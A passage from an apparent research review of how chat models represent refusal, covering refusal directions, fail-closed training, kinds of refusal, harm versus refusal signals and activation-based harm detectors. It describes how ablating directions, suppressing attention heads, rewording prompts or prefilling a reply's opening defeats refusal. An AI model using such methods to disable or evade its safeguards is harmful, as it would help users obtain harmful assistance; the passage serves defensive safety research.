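Pan and colleagues could predict whether the model would refuse by using the dominant direction as a linear classifier. It did about as well as the ordinary refusal direction in the later layers, but worse in the early ones. Removing the dominant direction of layer 25 during generation eliminated the fine-tuned model's ability to refuse. The model's text remained fluent, with a perplexity on ordinary instructions of 7.04, compared with 7.10 for the original model (lower is better).

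To interpret the smaller directions, the researchers used relevance propagation, which estimates how much each word of the prompt contributed to an activation's component along a direction. At layer 14, the dominant direction responded to the harmful subject of an example prompt. Another direction responded to words such as "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and counteracted the dominant direction later in the network, making refusal less likely. A third responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks, and made refusal more likely.

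These labels alone are weak evidence, since the published examples come from one handwritten prompt, but the researchers also tested one of the smaller directions causally. This direction was active when a prompt combined an imagined scenario with a demand that the reply open with an offer of help. The combination is typical of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request. Removing the direction made the fine-tuned model stop refusing PAIR prompts, but it still refused the other attacks. Fine-tuning had apparently taught the model to recognise this style of attack.

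A model that relies on such cues should be vulnerable when they are absent. Pan and colleagues tested this with harmful prompts reworded to avoid the terms that contributed most to refusal. After the model had trained on 80 examples of each attack, including this one, the reworded prompts still succeeded 42% of the time, while the four other attacks in the comparison succeeded at most 12% of the time.

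Another of their interventions is harder to interpret. They suppressed most of the smaller directions at once, except those that correlated strongly with harmfulness, and the model refused less. But its activations moved away from those of harmless prompts. The model may have refused less because its activations were unlike those produced during training.

All these results depend on a linear fit, which discards any nonlinear part of the shift, and on the geometry of one model. The researchers repeated the DPO training on Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B, but they report only those models' behaviour.

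They also offer a theorem that, if training has converged, every direction in the safety residual space helps the training objective on some pair of inputs. Their models trained for a single pass over the data, so convergence is doubtful. The proof also has a gap. They argue that a useless direction could be removed without changing the loss, which would contradict convergence. But two models with equal loss can both be optimal, and the stated objective doesn't penalise a shift that neither helps nor harms. The interventions are much better evidence that particular directions matter than the theorem is.

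### Building redundancy into a model

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried to train models to refuse without depending on any of their refusal directions, because a model can have many such directions and still stop refusing when one is ablated. They call ordinary refusal training "fail-open", like an electric lock that unlocks when the power fails. In the models they examined, six kinds of jailbreak all weakened the difference-in-means refusal direction, by as much as 83%.

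Each of their ten training rounds uses Wollschläger and colleagues' optimiser to find a direction that controls refusal in the current model, and adds it to a list. The model then trains to refuse harmful requests while every direction on the list is ablated at all layers and tokens. To lower the loss, it has to learn to refuse without using any of them. The ablation is not applied to harmless requests, where the loss keeps the model's output close to the original model's. The original model generated nearly all the refusals and helpful answers in the training data, so the model being trained does not also have to learn a new style.

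Coalson and Hong applied this to five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Averaged over the models and the six attacks, the attack success rate was 1.6%, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% for four other training-based defences. The models complied with 88.5% of harmless requests on average, compared with 70.5% to 77.8% under the other defences. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training and teaches it to behave safely anyway, had the next-lowest attack success rate. It was 0.44 percentage points higher, a difference just short of statistical significance.

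A control run supports the idea that redundancy made the difference. Each round of the control ablated only the newest direction, so the model could keep using the old ones. On Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate was about five times as high as with the full method. On Llama 3 8B, the control model also had several directions that induced refusal when added, but ablating all ten directions together raised harmful compliance from 0% to 97%, compared with a rise from 0% to 1% in the model trained with the full method. Having several directions that can each cause refusal is therefore not enough for redundancy.

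The ten directions explain only part of the trained model's robustness. In Llama 3 8B, the first five were active on harmful prompts, and jailbreaks weakened them by between 10% and 58%. The last five were barely active. The model still refused with all ten ablated, so something else must have been producing the refusals. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds push refusal into nonlinear mechanisms that a search for directions would miss.

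The training rewards the model for refusing when the listed directions are removed, so a fairer test uses directions that were not on the list. The researchers computed new directions in the trained models. Ablating a new difference-in-means vector had almost no effect, but ablating a newly optimised direction still made Llama 3 8B comply with 17% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the original model.

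### Does relying on one direction make a model brittle?

Coalson and Hong's most direct evidence that it does comes from a Gemma 2 9B model trained with a different defence. FlipAttack, a jailbreak that disguises a request by reordering its text, succeeded against this model 82% of the time and reduced the model's activation along the refusal direction by 96%. In this case the attack worked by suppressing the direction, since its success rate fell to zero when the researchers restored the direction during generation but was still 80% when they added a random vector of the same length instead.

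Their comparisons across defences complicate the general claim. The table gives how often harmful requests succeeded when the researchers ablated each model's own difference-in-means vector, and the average success rate of the six jailbreaks.

| Model | Training | Direction ablated | Jailbreak average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | original | 91.0% | 40.9% |
| | latent adversarial | 56.5% | 3.3% |
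| | fail-closed | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | original | 92.0% | 10.9% |
| | latent adversarial | 51.5% | 2.0% |
| | fail-closed | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | original | 60.0% | 47.5% |
| | latent adversarial | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| | fail-closed | 0.0% | 4.6% |

After latent adversarial training, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B still lost more than half of their refusals when one direction was removed, but jailbreak prompts rarely worked on them. A model can depend on a direction and still resist jailbreak prompts, as long as prompts cannot suppress that direction.

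A model can also resist ablation but remain vulnerable to other attacks. The fail-closed Gemma 2 9B kept refusing after ablation of either its difference-in-means vector or a newly optimised direction, but FlipAttack succeeded against it 21.5% of the time. Llama 3 8B, also given fail-closed training, complied with harmful requests between 83.5% and 87.5% of the time when an attacker could write the first few words of its reply. Such an attack bypasses the opening words in which refusals usually begin. Training on refusals with more varied openings is another way to spread refusal out.

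Dependence on one direction is thus one of several causes of brittleness. Removing this dependence helped in all five models and in Granite 4.1 8B, a 2026 model from IBM, where the average attack success rate fell from 46.0% to 1.9%. None of these is a reasoning model, and Coalson and Hong caution that reasoning training may produce refusal mechanisms that take a different form.

### Whether the three studies found the same structure

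Wollschläger and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues' work as further evidence for multiple independent refusal directions. Pan and colleagues' directions are perpendicular, but Wollschläger and colleagues' own experiments showed that this does not guarantee independence under intervention. The relevance scores suggest that the directions are not independent, because the smaller ones at layer 14 feed into the dominant one at layer 25. Ablating a smaller direction should therefore change how strongly the model represents the dominant one, which representational independence rules out.

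Most of the smaller directions would not belong in a refusal cone either, because every direction in a cone has to control refusal of harmful requests in general. The direction that responded to PAIR prompts affected only that style of attack, and the one for fictional framing made refusal less likely. These directions seem instead to represent features of the prompt that influence whether the model refuses. The dominant direction is a better candidate, since removing it ended refusal altogether.

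The same optimiser produced the fail-closed directions and the cones, so they are expected to be similar in kind. But each fail-closed direction comes from a model that had just been trained to refuse without the previous ones. These directions show that training can create redundant ways to refuse, and the comparison with the original models suggests that ordinary safety training had not done so.

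The three studies are therefore better read as describing different things: directions that can control refusal in a finished model, changes that one round of fine-tuning made, and mechanisms that a new kind of training introduced. They agree that a model can have several refusal-related directions and still lose its refusals when one of them is removed. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, a forum post on two perpendicular refusal directions for two categories of harm, notes that there is no proof yet that components with different geometry have different causes.

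Researchers could settle part of the question by fitting a refusal cone to Llama 3.1 8B before and after Pan and colleagues' fine-tuning, checking whether the dominant direction lies inside it, and ablating each smaller direction to see which parts of the cone weaken.

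## Different reasons for refusing

The refusal directions and cones described so far were all derived from harmful requests. Chat models also decline to transcribe audio they cannot hear, to summarise an article the user forgot to paste, and to name the winner of a prize awarded after their training data ends. These replies offer a way to test whether a single direction controls refusal in general or represents harm, because only a general refusal direction should have much effect on them.

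### Eleven kinds of request

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Faaiz Joad, Majd Hawasly and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of request. Seven concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes, and advice that calls for a professional. The other four are questions that treat the model as a person, incomplete requests, questions with no definite answer, and tasks the model lacks the means to do. Each direction is a difference-in-means vector computed from 32 prompts the model should refuse and 32 it should answer.

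In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for hate speech and crime had a cosine similarity of 0.92, while the similarity between those for general safety and incomplete requests was only 0.13. A clustering algorithm put the seven safety directions in one group and the other four in another. Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences, because directions computed from fresh samples of the same kind had average cosine similarities of about 0.97 or more.

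Intermediate cosines are harder to interpret. The paper gives 0.4 to 0.6 as typical, but these values don't necessarily indicate a shared refusal component. Ten of the eleven directions subtract an average taken from the same pool of harmless prompts, and that alone can make them similar. For example, suppose the averages for hate speech, incomplete requests and harmless prompts are the orthogonal vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The difference vectors are then (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), which have a cosine of 0.5. Interventions are a better test of whether the directions share anything that matters for refusal.

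### Steering changes the reason given

Joad and colleagues steered Gemma, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B along each of the eleven directions. Half of their test prompts called for a refusal and half for an answer, and they chose the prompts so that each model refused 50% of each half without steering. Strong steering along any of the directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts in each half. The other two models behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect on Llama and almost none on Qwen. The researchers conclude that the directions act as a single control on refusal, with nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

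Weaker steering is a better test of this than strong steering, because a model that refuses everything looks the same whichever direction was used. In a separate series of runs, Llama refused 44% of harmful prompts and 26% of harmless ones before steering. Gentle steering raised these rates to 46–60% and 30–34%, depending on the direction, so the trade-offs were indeed similar. In Gemma, the directions differed more at medium strength. The direction for professional advice made the model refuse 82% of harmless prompts, compared with 38% for the incomplete-request direction, although both made it refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts.

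The directions differed most in the reasons the model gave for refusing. When asked how to steal from an old lady, Gemma normally replied that stealing is wrong. When steered along the direction for unsupported tasks, it replied that it was a text-based AI without a body. For each direction, the researchers tested 25 harmful requests that the unedited model already refused, and used a language model to sort the replies by the reason given. With the direction for unsupported tasks, every refusal from Gemma cited the model's limitations. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% treated the request as unclear. The effect was less consistent in the other models. Llama and Qwen most often cited safety even when steered along the direction for questions that treat the model as a person.

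Ablation gives better evidence that different refusals share a component. After one safety-derived direction was removed, Gemma refused at most 15% of the safety-related requests it had refused before, but it still refused 34% to 45% of the requests it had refused in the other four categories. More than half of the refusals unrelated to safety therefore depended on the safety direction.

However, the result depends on the choice of prompts. In Gemma, ablating any one of the eleven category directions removed at most 14% of refusals across a mixed set of requests. The direction from the WildGuardMix safety dataset removed only 2%, but a direction from another selection of 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the same dataset removed 76%. Joad and colleagues also report that a direction built from all eleven kinds of request removed 70% to 87% of refusals in the three models. In their appendix,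 those figures are for directions built from other selections of prompts, and the evenly mixed direction averages only 35% to 46%. A shared component probably exists, but averaging over more kinds of refusal is not a reliable way to find it.

### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues explain the pattern with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents an activation using a few features from a large learned dictionary. For each kind of request, they looked for features that were active more often when the model refused than when it answered a harmless prompt. Steering along the average of the top ten features again increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, while steering along random features had a much weaker effect.

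On their reading, the refusal directions combine a core of shared features with a long tail of features for particular topics and styles. Two directions can then be written as

r₁ = c + s₁ and r₂ = c + s₂,

where c is the shared part and s₁ and s₂ are specific. If all three parts are perpendicular and equally long, r₁ and r₂ have a cosine of only 0.5, but adding either one moves the activation equally far along c. This would explain why different directions produce similar refusal rates and different excuses.

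The evidence for the size of the core is weaker. At each of three layers in Gemma, the researchers listed the 1,000 features that best separated refusals from answers for each kind of request. Between 878 and 893 features appeared on all eleven lists. But a sparse autoencoder activates few features at a time, so lists this long may include many features that barely separate the two groups, and could then overlap for reasons unrelated to refusal. Comparing much shorter lists would be more convincing.

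GPT-4's descriptions of the features are also open to doubt. It labelled one feature as a request for missing input when given the combined data, but as a request for malware and doxxing when given only the examples about crime. Joad and colleagues take this as a sign that the feature's meaning depends on context. The feature might instead represent something all these prompts share, such as the coming refusal, while the label describes the topic of the examples. Features in the tail are easier to name. Some respond to requests for stock tips with a date attached, others to requests to draw a picture or transcribe audio.

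### Not knowing and not being willing

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses more tightly controlled prompts to compare two reasons for refusing. There are 213 sets, each with four prompts that share a topic and a template. One set might contain requests for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist (a knowledge-based refusal) and of a real private individual (a safety-based refusal). The other two prompts are controls, each a minimal edit of a refused prompt that makes the question answerable or harmless.

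The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and a version of each that they fine-tuned to refuse for both reasons. They kept only sets in which all six models refused both refusal prompts and answered both controls.

Prompts with the same template will have similar activations whether or not the refusals share a mechanism. To rule out this explanation, Son and colleagues compared the activations of the two refused prompts with each other, and those of the two controls with each other. The controls were more alike at every layer of every model. In Llama, for example, their cosine similarity was 0.94, compared with 0.90 for the refused prompts. They conclude that templates don't explain the similarity of the refused prompts. But if templates were the whole explanation, the controls should be at least as similar as the refused prompts, as they were.

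Their next step handled templates better. They subtracted each control from its refused prompt and averaged the results, which gave one direction for knowledge and one for safety. A refused prompt and its control share a template and a topic, so the subtraction should remove most of the effect of both. At the layer where they agreed best, the two directions still had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. Some of this agreement could come from the edits used to make the controls, if the knowledge edits and the safety edits both tend to replace an unusual target with an ordinary one. The researchers also found strong alignment in two more recent models and in a second matched dataset.

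To measure how much is common, they split each direction, scaled to length one, into a part along the line midway between the two and a part perpendicular to it. For a cosine of c, the lengths of the parts are

common: √((1 + c) / 2)

specific: √((1 − c) / 2).

This gives lengths of 0.92–0.95 for the common part and 0.32–0.39 for the specific part. These lengths follow from the cosine, so they add no evidence. The length of the common part also makes the directions seem more similar than they are, since two perpendicular directions would each have a common part of 0.71 on this measure.

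A probe trained to tell safety refusals from their controls was 80% to 86% accurate on the knowledge prompts, about as accurate as it was on safety prompts. A probe trained on the knowledge prompts was about 95% accurate on those, but only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more heavily on the shared component. A simpler possibility is that the probe trained on the knowledge prompts learned to look for made-up names, which are easy to detect. That would not help on safety prompts, where the targets are real.

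### Commit, then specify

Son and colleagues propose that a model first determines that it will refuse and then, in later layers, why. They found that the activations moved apart along a knowledge-specific direction only in the last few layers. They also applied the fine-tuned Llama's output matrix to its final-layer directions. The common direction corresponded to words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two directions separated "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

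The order of events is less certain than the name suggests. The last layers turn activations into words, so differences in wording should be largest there whatever happened earlier. The models must also represent the difference between a fictional person and a real one well before the final layers, and the asymmetry between the probes was present from early layers on. The results suggest that the stated reason takes shape late, but they don't show that the model settled on refusing before it had identified a reason.

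Steering along either direction generally made the fine-tuned models refuse more of the controls, strongly in Llama and only slightly in Gemma. In a published example, the specific parts changed the reason the model gave for refusing, as they had in Joad and colleagues' experiments. The partial losses under ablation in Gemma are still better evidence than the steering results that refusals for other reasons depend on something that safety refusals also use.

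### One feature for the opening word

If the common direction favours "sorry", it may represent a way of starting a sentence rather than a decision to refuse. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) examines this problem in models with fewer than five billion parameters. When such a model cannot answer a question, it may refuse or confabulate, which means confidently giving a wrong answer.

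Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 of 784 factual questions correctly, got 402 wrong and refused 147. All the refusals were on questions about events after its supposed training cutoff, and nearly all began with some version of "As of my knowledge cutoff". A probe on the final layer distinguished refusals from confabulations with 89% accuracy, compared with 82% for the best classifier that saw only the question's text and category. So the activations contained some information about the coming refusal that was hard to get from the prompt. But when Kazei applied the model's output matrix to the probe's direction, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as".

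A sparse autoencoder broke this direction down into features for polite and formal wording: hedges about the present moment, official language, courteous phrasing and apology. Feature 2191 makes "As" more likely as the opening word. Pushing the activation along this feature's direction made all 30 tested confabulations begin with a typical refusal word. The apology feature was active on 97% of refusals, but pushing along its direction never produced "Sorry" or "Oops".

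Kazei's conclusion from this, that only feature 2191 writes the opening word and carries the causal effect, is a little too strong. Pushing along the apology feature sometimes made replies start with "There", and eight of those replies were refusals. Most of the other features had no causal test of their own. The autoencoder also came from the base model and captured only about half of the variance in the chat model's activations.

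### A decision or a way of starting a sentence

A model can open with a refusal word and still answer the question. Kazei took questions the model had answered with confabulations and pushed its activations along the probe's direction by about their own length. After the push, 97% of the responses began with refusal words, but only 30% were refusals. For example, when asked who directed the film *Emilia Pérez*, the model originally gave a wrong name. After the push, it began with "As of 2024" and gave a different wrong name. Over half of the answers that were originally correct stayed correct under the same push.

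Kazei then forced the reply to begin with "As" without changing the activations. This turned 37% of the confabulations into refusals, which is not distinguishable from 30% in a sample of 30. On this evidence, the direction only determines the first word.

The experiment's design almost guarantees that result. The push came after the last layer, at the last token of the prompt, where no later layer or token uses the activation, so it could affect only the first word of the response. The experiment can't show whether an earlier layer encodes a decision to refuse, and Kazei leaves pushes at earlier layers to future work.

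The same limitation makes the opposite push more informative. A moderate push away from refusal left only 12 of 30 refusals in place and turned 16 into confabulations, while random vectors of the same length left at least 29 in place. The push didn't change anything the model had computed in earlier layers, including whatever had made "As" likely. A different first word was therefore often enough to overturn any decision to refuse that the model had already made. Llama 3 8B had the same weakness on harmful requests when an attacker wrote the start of its reply, even after fail-closed training.

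Refusal directions from middle layers may represent more than the opening words of a refusal. In Arditi's follow-up on Qwen 1.8B, ablating the direction in a few middle layers was enough to stop refusals. These layers come before the model chooses a word, so the direction there must do more than encode the final choice of "I'm sorry". It could still work mainly by making such an opening more likely. Researchers could test this by adding the middle-layer direction and forcing the reply to open as an answer. If the model broke off and refused anyway, the direction would represent more than an opening.

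The low cosines between the eleven kinds of refusal don't by themselves imply separate mechanisms, because two directions can be nearly perpendicular and still have the same effect on the output. In Kazei's results, the probe's direction and that of feature 2191 are 81 degrees apart, yet both make the model open with a refusal word. A third direction, optimised to produce such an opening, is 50 degrees from feature 2191 and works with a smaller push than either.

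No one has tested whether the direction in Qwen3-1.7B matches the one for harmful requests. A result from Gemma 2 2B hints that knowledge refusals involve more than the last layer. Kazei pushed the activation at layer 19, which has further layers after it, by about a third of its length. This turned 30% of confabulations into refusals, compared with 3% to 7% for random vectors. The forced-opening comparison covers only Qwen, so Gemma's refusals too may have followed from the first word.

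## Judging a request harmful and deciding to refuse

Researchers cannot use the prompts from which Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction to tell whether it represents harm or refusal. They need harmless requests that a model refuses, or harmful ones that it answers. Llama 3 8B, for example, refuses to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", although a strangle is an ordinary trade in financial options. Chat models also comply with some plainly harmful requests.

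Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used both kinds of mistake to argue that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal in different places. They studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

### The end of the request and the end of the template

They read activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last post-instruction token, just before the reply. Both positions can attend to the whole request, but only the later one can also attend to the template markers after the request.

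When the researchers left out those markers, the share of harmful AdvBench requests that the models refused fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. The models still refused most requests, so refusal does not depend wholly on the markers. The drop may overstate how often the models gave harmful answers, because responses counted as refusals only if they contained stock refusal phrases. In one published example, when asked for a tutorial on manipulating people, Llama 2 gave an introduction to stage magic.

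The main test asks what the activations at each position cluster by. At every layer, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of refused harmful requests to get one centre and those of accepted harmless requests to get another. They then scored each new activation x:

s(x) = cos(x, refused-harmful centre) − cos(x, accepted-harmless centre)

A positive score means that x is closer to the refused harmful requests. The researchers could not tell from ordinary prompts whether harm or refusal drives the score, so they scored requests that the models had wrongly accepted or refused. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that had been accepted mostly scored as harmful, and harmless requests that had been refused mostly scored as harmless. At the last post-instruction token, both results reversed. The reversal began in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in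 Llama 2.

However, the two positions may have been tested on different prompts. The appendix suggests that a harmful request counted as accepted at the earlier position if the model complied without the template markers, and at the later position if it complied with them. Such requests were easy to find in AdvBench for the earlier position, but the researchers had to add requests from a broader benchmark for the later one. A plot for Llama 2 avoids this problem by showing both scores for every request. In that plot, refused harmless requests had clearly negative harmfulness scores, and many, but not all, accepted harmful requests had positive ones.

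The harmfulness direction is the difference-in-means vector between harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request. In Llama 2, it has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction, which is taken from the last post-instruction token. Adding either direction to harmless requests makes models refuse. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time at its best layer, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. Ordinary steering therefore cannot distinguish the two directions, since either can cause a refusal.

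### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which the two directions should produce opposite answers. They followed a request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, with a question asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, the unsteered model should say "No".

Suppose the researchers now steer the model while it processes the request. If the added direction represents harm, the model should treat the request as harmful and switch to "Certainly". If the direction only promotes refusal, the model should keep saying "No", since that is the answer that resembles a refusal. With harmful requests, the predictions run the other way. The outcomes in Qwen2 were:

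| Request | Unsteered answer | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | adding it moves answers to "Certainly" | adding it mostly keeps "No"; subtracting it tends to give "Certainly" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | subtracting it moves answers to "No" | subtracting it keeps "Certainly" |

When the refusal direction was subtracted from harmless requests, the model tended to say that the requests could cause harm. If that direction represented harm, subtracting it should have made the requests seem even safer.

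This is stronger evidence than clustering because changing the activation changed the model's stated judgment of harm. Activations can cluster by a property that no later layer uses. A direction that only made refusal more likely would have shifted the answers the opposite way.

The comparison is still flawed because the researchers added the two directions at different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to all input tokens, including the template markers. The refusal direction had almost no effect when they added it only to the request. This shows that the directions have different effects at the same tokens, but the opposite effects depend on steering at different tokens. The researchers also varied the question's wording between models, because some models ignored the question and responded to the original request.

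Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tried to extend the result in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, with mixed success. Steering along a harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. But in a rerun that compared the harm direction with a random direction of the same length, the harm direction flipped none of Llama's replies and pushed them towards "safe". The original study didn't include Llama 3.1, so this doesn't refute the earlier finding, but the causal evidence is now better for Qwen than for Llama.

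### What jailbreaks leave in place

If models represent harm and refusal separately, a jailbreak could work by making a request look harmless to the model, or by stopping the model from refusing a request it still represents as harmful. The two cases need different remedies, according to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts. Developers would need to repair the link between harm and refusal if the model still represents the request as harmful, and to improve the safety data if it doesn't. Refusal rates alone cannot distinguish these cases, and the researchers withdrew their attempt to do so with a probe.

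If the representation of harm survives, developers would need to repair its link to refusal; otherwise, they would need to improve the safety data. Refusal rates alone cannot distinguish these cases, and the researchers withdrew their attempt to do so with a probe.

In a 2024 paper, Arditi and colleagues examined an attack on Qwen 1.8B that appends an optimised string, called an adversarial suffix, to harmful requests. The suffix reduced the activation's similarity to the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. The attention heads that normally wrote most strongly to the refusal direction attended to the adversarial suffix instead of the request. This explains how the refusal signal weakened in one small model under one suffix, but the researchers had no separate measure of harmfulness.

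Zhao and colleagues measured a harmfulness score as well as a refusal score. Adversarial suffixes and role-play templates generally made the refusal score negative, but the harmfulness score sometimes stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes made the harmfulness score negative too. Rewording changes the request itself, so some of the reworded prompts may also look less harmful to a human reader.

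Conversations with several turns show a similar pattern. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that, in most settings, directions taken from the request separated harmful from harmless conversations better than directions taken from the post-instruction tokens.

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for the attention heads behind this pattern in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They measured how much each head contributed to the refusal direction on harmful requests that the model refused, and on successful jailbreak versions of the same requests. In each model, about 20 heads, mostly in early layers, contributed less on the jailbreak versions, while a similar number, mostly in middle layers, contributed more.

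Suppressing the early heads raised compliance with ordinary harmful requests, without any attack, from about 0% to 99.5% in Llama 3 and 83.7% in Llama 2. Suppressing random heads instead resulted in 4.0% and 10.2% compliance, respectively. Weakening these early heads is therefore enough to cause compliance, though real attacks may also work in other ways.

The claim that the middle-layer heads preserve a representation of harm is less well supported. Yin and colleagues measured activity along the refusal direction, not along a separate harmfulness direction. When they traced the activity to individual tokens, the middle-layer heads responded strongly to the text of the attack template but hardly differed from the early heads on the harmful request itself. The middle-layer heads may therefore be responding partly to the style of a jailbreak. Testing harmless requests in the same templates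 would help to separate the two explanations.

Some attacks supply the opening words of the model's reply. A transformer computes its activations on the request before it processes the reply, so these attacks cannot change them. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) therefore treats the intact harm reading as a consequence of the architecture, not as a finding. The harm representation still influences refusal under these attacks, but the opening words usually outweigh it. Under a weakened attack, Qwen2.5 1.5B refused 41 requests and complied with 29, and refusal was more likely when the harm reading was stronger (AUC 0.63 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance). Under the full attack, adding the harm direction during the reply restored refusal on 48% of requests, compared with 14% for random directions.

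### Recognition and execution axes

In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) propose a similar division between a recognition axis, which represents harmful meaning, and an execution axis, which produces refusal. They compare each model with a copy in which the attention heads most important for refusal are inactive, so that they don't have to compare different tokens.

Let D_on be the difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts in the normal model, and D_off the same difference with those heads inactive. The recognition axis comes from a probe that follows D_off. The execution axis comes from a probe that approximately follows

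D_on − D_off,

which is the part of the difference that the refusal heads add.

The cosine between the two axes was about −0.9 in early layers and moved towards the level of random vectors in deep ones. Wu and colleagues interpret this as an early reflex that links recognition to refusal and later disappears. The negative cosine in early layers could also result from the subtraction, simply because the difference is larger when the heads are inactive. For example, if D_on is (1, 0) and D_off is (2, 0), the execution axis is (−1, 0), which points directly away from the recognition axis.

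The steering experiments are more direct. The researchers added the recognition axis while the model processed 100 ambiguous prompts, such as a question about how to silence someone, and counted how often it interpreted them in a harmful sense. Separately, they added the execution axis while it processed harmless Alpaca prompts.

| Model | Harmful interpretations with recognition axis | Share of those that were refusals | Harmless prompts refused with execution axis |
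|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 9.5% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 93.2% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96% | 93.8% | 18% |

The names of the axes fit only Llama's results well. In Mistral and Qwen, the recognition axis usually triggered refusal, and it did so more often on these prompts than the execution axis did on harmless ones. Even the Llama result has a simpler explanation, because half of the ambiguous prompts asked for a narrative, and a model can write a grim story without breaking any rule that would require refusal.

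Wu and colleagues also amplified the recognition axis with the refusal heads inactive and saw no refusals. This shows that refusal requires those heads, but it cannot show that recognition and refusal are independent when the heads work normally.

Models can also recognise a problem with a harmless request and still not refuse it. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) studied questions whose construction makes them impossible to answer. Across eleven models, the direction for recognising such questions had an average cosine of 0.087 with the safety-refusal direction, and the models rarely used standard refusal language even when they recognised the problem.

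Reblitz-Richardson tested more directly what information refusal uses, by swapping parts of the activations between matched requests that called for opposite moral judgments. In OLMo-3 7B, swapping the harm direction alone reproduced 33% of the full swap's effect on refusal. Swapping sixteen dimensions of broader moral content reproduced only 24% of the effect on refusal, but 66% of the effect on the model's moral judgment. This suggests that refusal in OLMo depends more on harm than on morality in general, although with 42 pairs the confidence interval for the contrast includes zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, the moral-content swap reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, so refusal and moral judgment seem much less separate in that model.

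### Detecting harm from the model's own activations

If a model still represents a request as harmful when it fails to refuse, a developer could use that representation to catch requests the model would wrongly accept. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that does this, Latent Guard, from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It averages the clustering score at the last token of the request over all layers and labels the request harmful if the average is positive. It needs no second model and classifies the request before the reply begins.

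They compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a classifier that Meta trained for this task, on requests that each chat model had handled wrongly. Each table cell gives Latent Guard's accuracy first and Llama Guard 3's second.

| Requests handled wrongly | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix attacks | 100.0% vs 100.0% | 91.0% vs 99.2% | 100.0% vs 97.8% |
| Persuasion | 41.6% vs 0.0% | 65.0% vs 6.8% | 75.0% vs 17.8% |
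| Attack templates | 100.0% vs 76.0% | 100.0% vs 50.0% | 53.5% vs 91.4% |
| Harmless but refused | 100.0% vs 84.4% | 78.5% vs 50.0% | 91.6% vs 50.0% |
| Harmful but accepted | 93.9% vs 45.5% | 59.3% vs 37.3% | 54.6% vs 59.4% |

Latent Guard did better in eleven of the fifteen comparisons and worse in three. Its largest advantage was on persuasion, where Llama Guard 3 detected almost nothing.

The advantage did not carry over to less familiar data. On ToxicChat, a collection of user conversations, Llama Guard 3 caught 47.2% of unsafe inputs, while the Qwen2 and Llama 3 versions of Latent Guard caught 34.0% and 31.7%. The Llama 2 version caught 72.7%, but correctly passed only 35.3% of safe inputs. On another dataset, adding about 50 examples of sexual content raised the Qwen2 version's accuracy on that category from 21.5% to 94.1%.

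Yin and colleagues' detector combines readings from many parts of the model and needs no training either. On ten benchmarks, the Llama 3 8B version averaged an F1 score of 0.888, a measure that reflects both missed harms and false alarms. The trained classifiers WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.880 and 0.599. The Llama 2 7B version scored 0.752, so the method's performance depends on the model it is applied to.

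Zhao and colleagues also tested whether their harmfulness signal survives adversarial fine-tuning, which trains a model to comply with harmful requests. After training on 50 to 400 examples, the models accepted new harmful requests, but the requests' harmfulness scores hardly changed, so a detector based on the scores would still have flagged them. Adding a refusal direction recomputed after fine-tuning still made the model refuse harmless requests, though the effect was slightly weaker. This kind of training therefore seems to change when the model uses its refusal mechanism more than it changes the representation of either harmfulness or refusal. The experiment covers only narrow fine-tuning on a few hundred examples.

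### Different tokens or different concepts?

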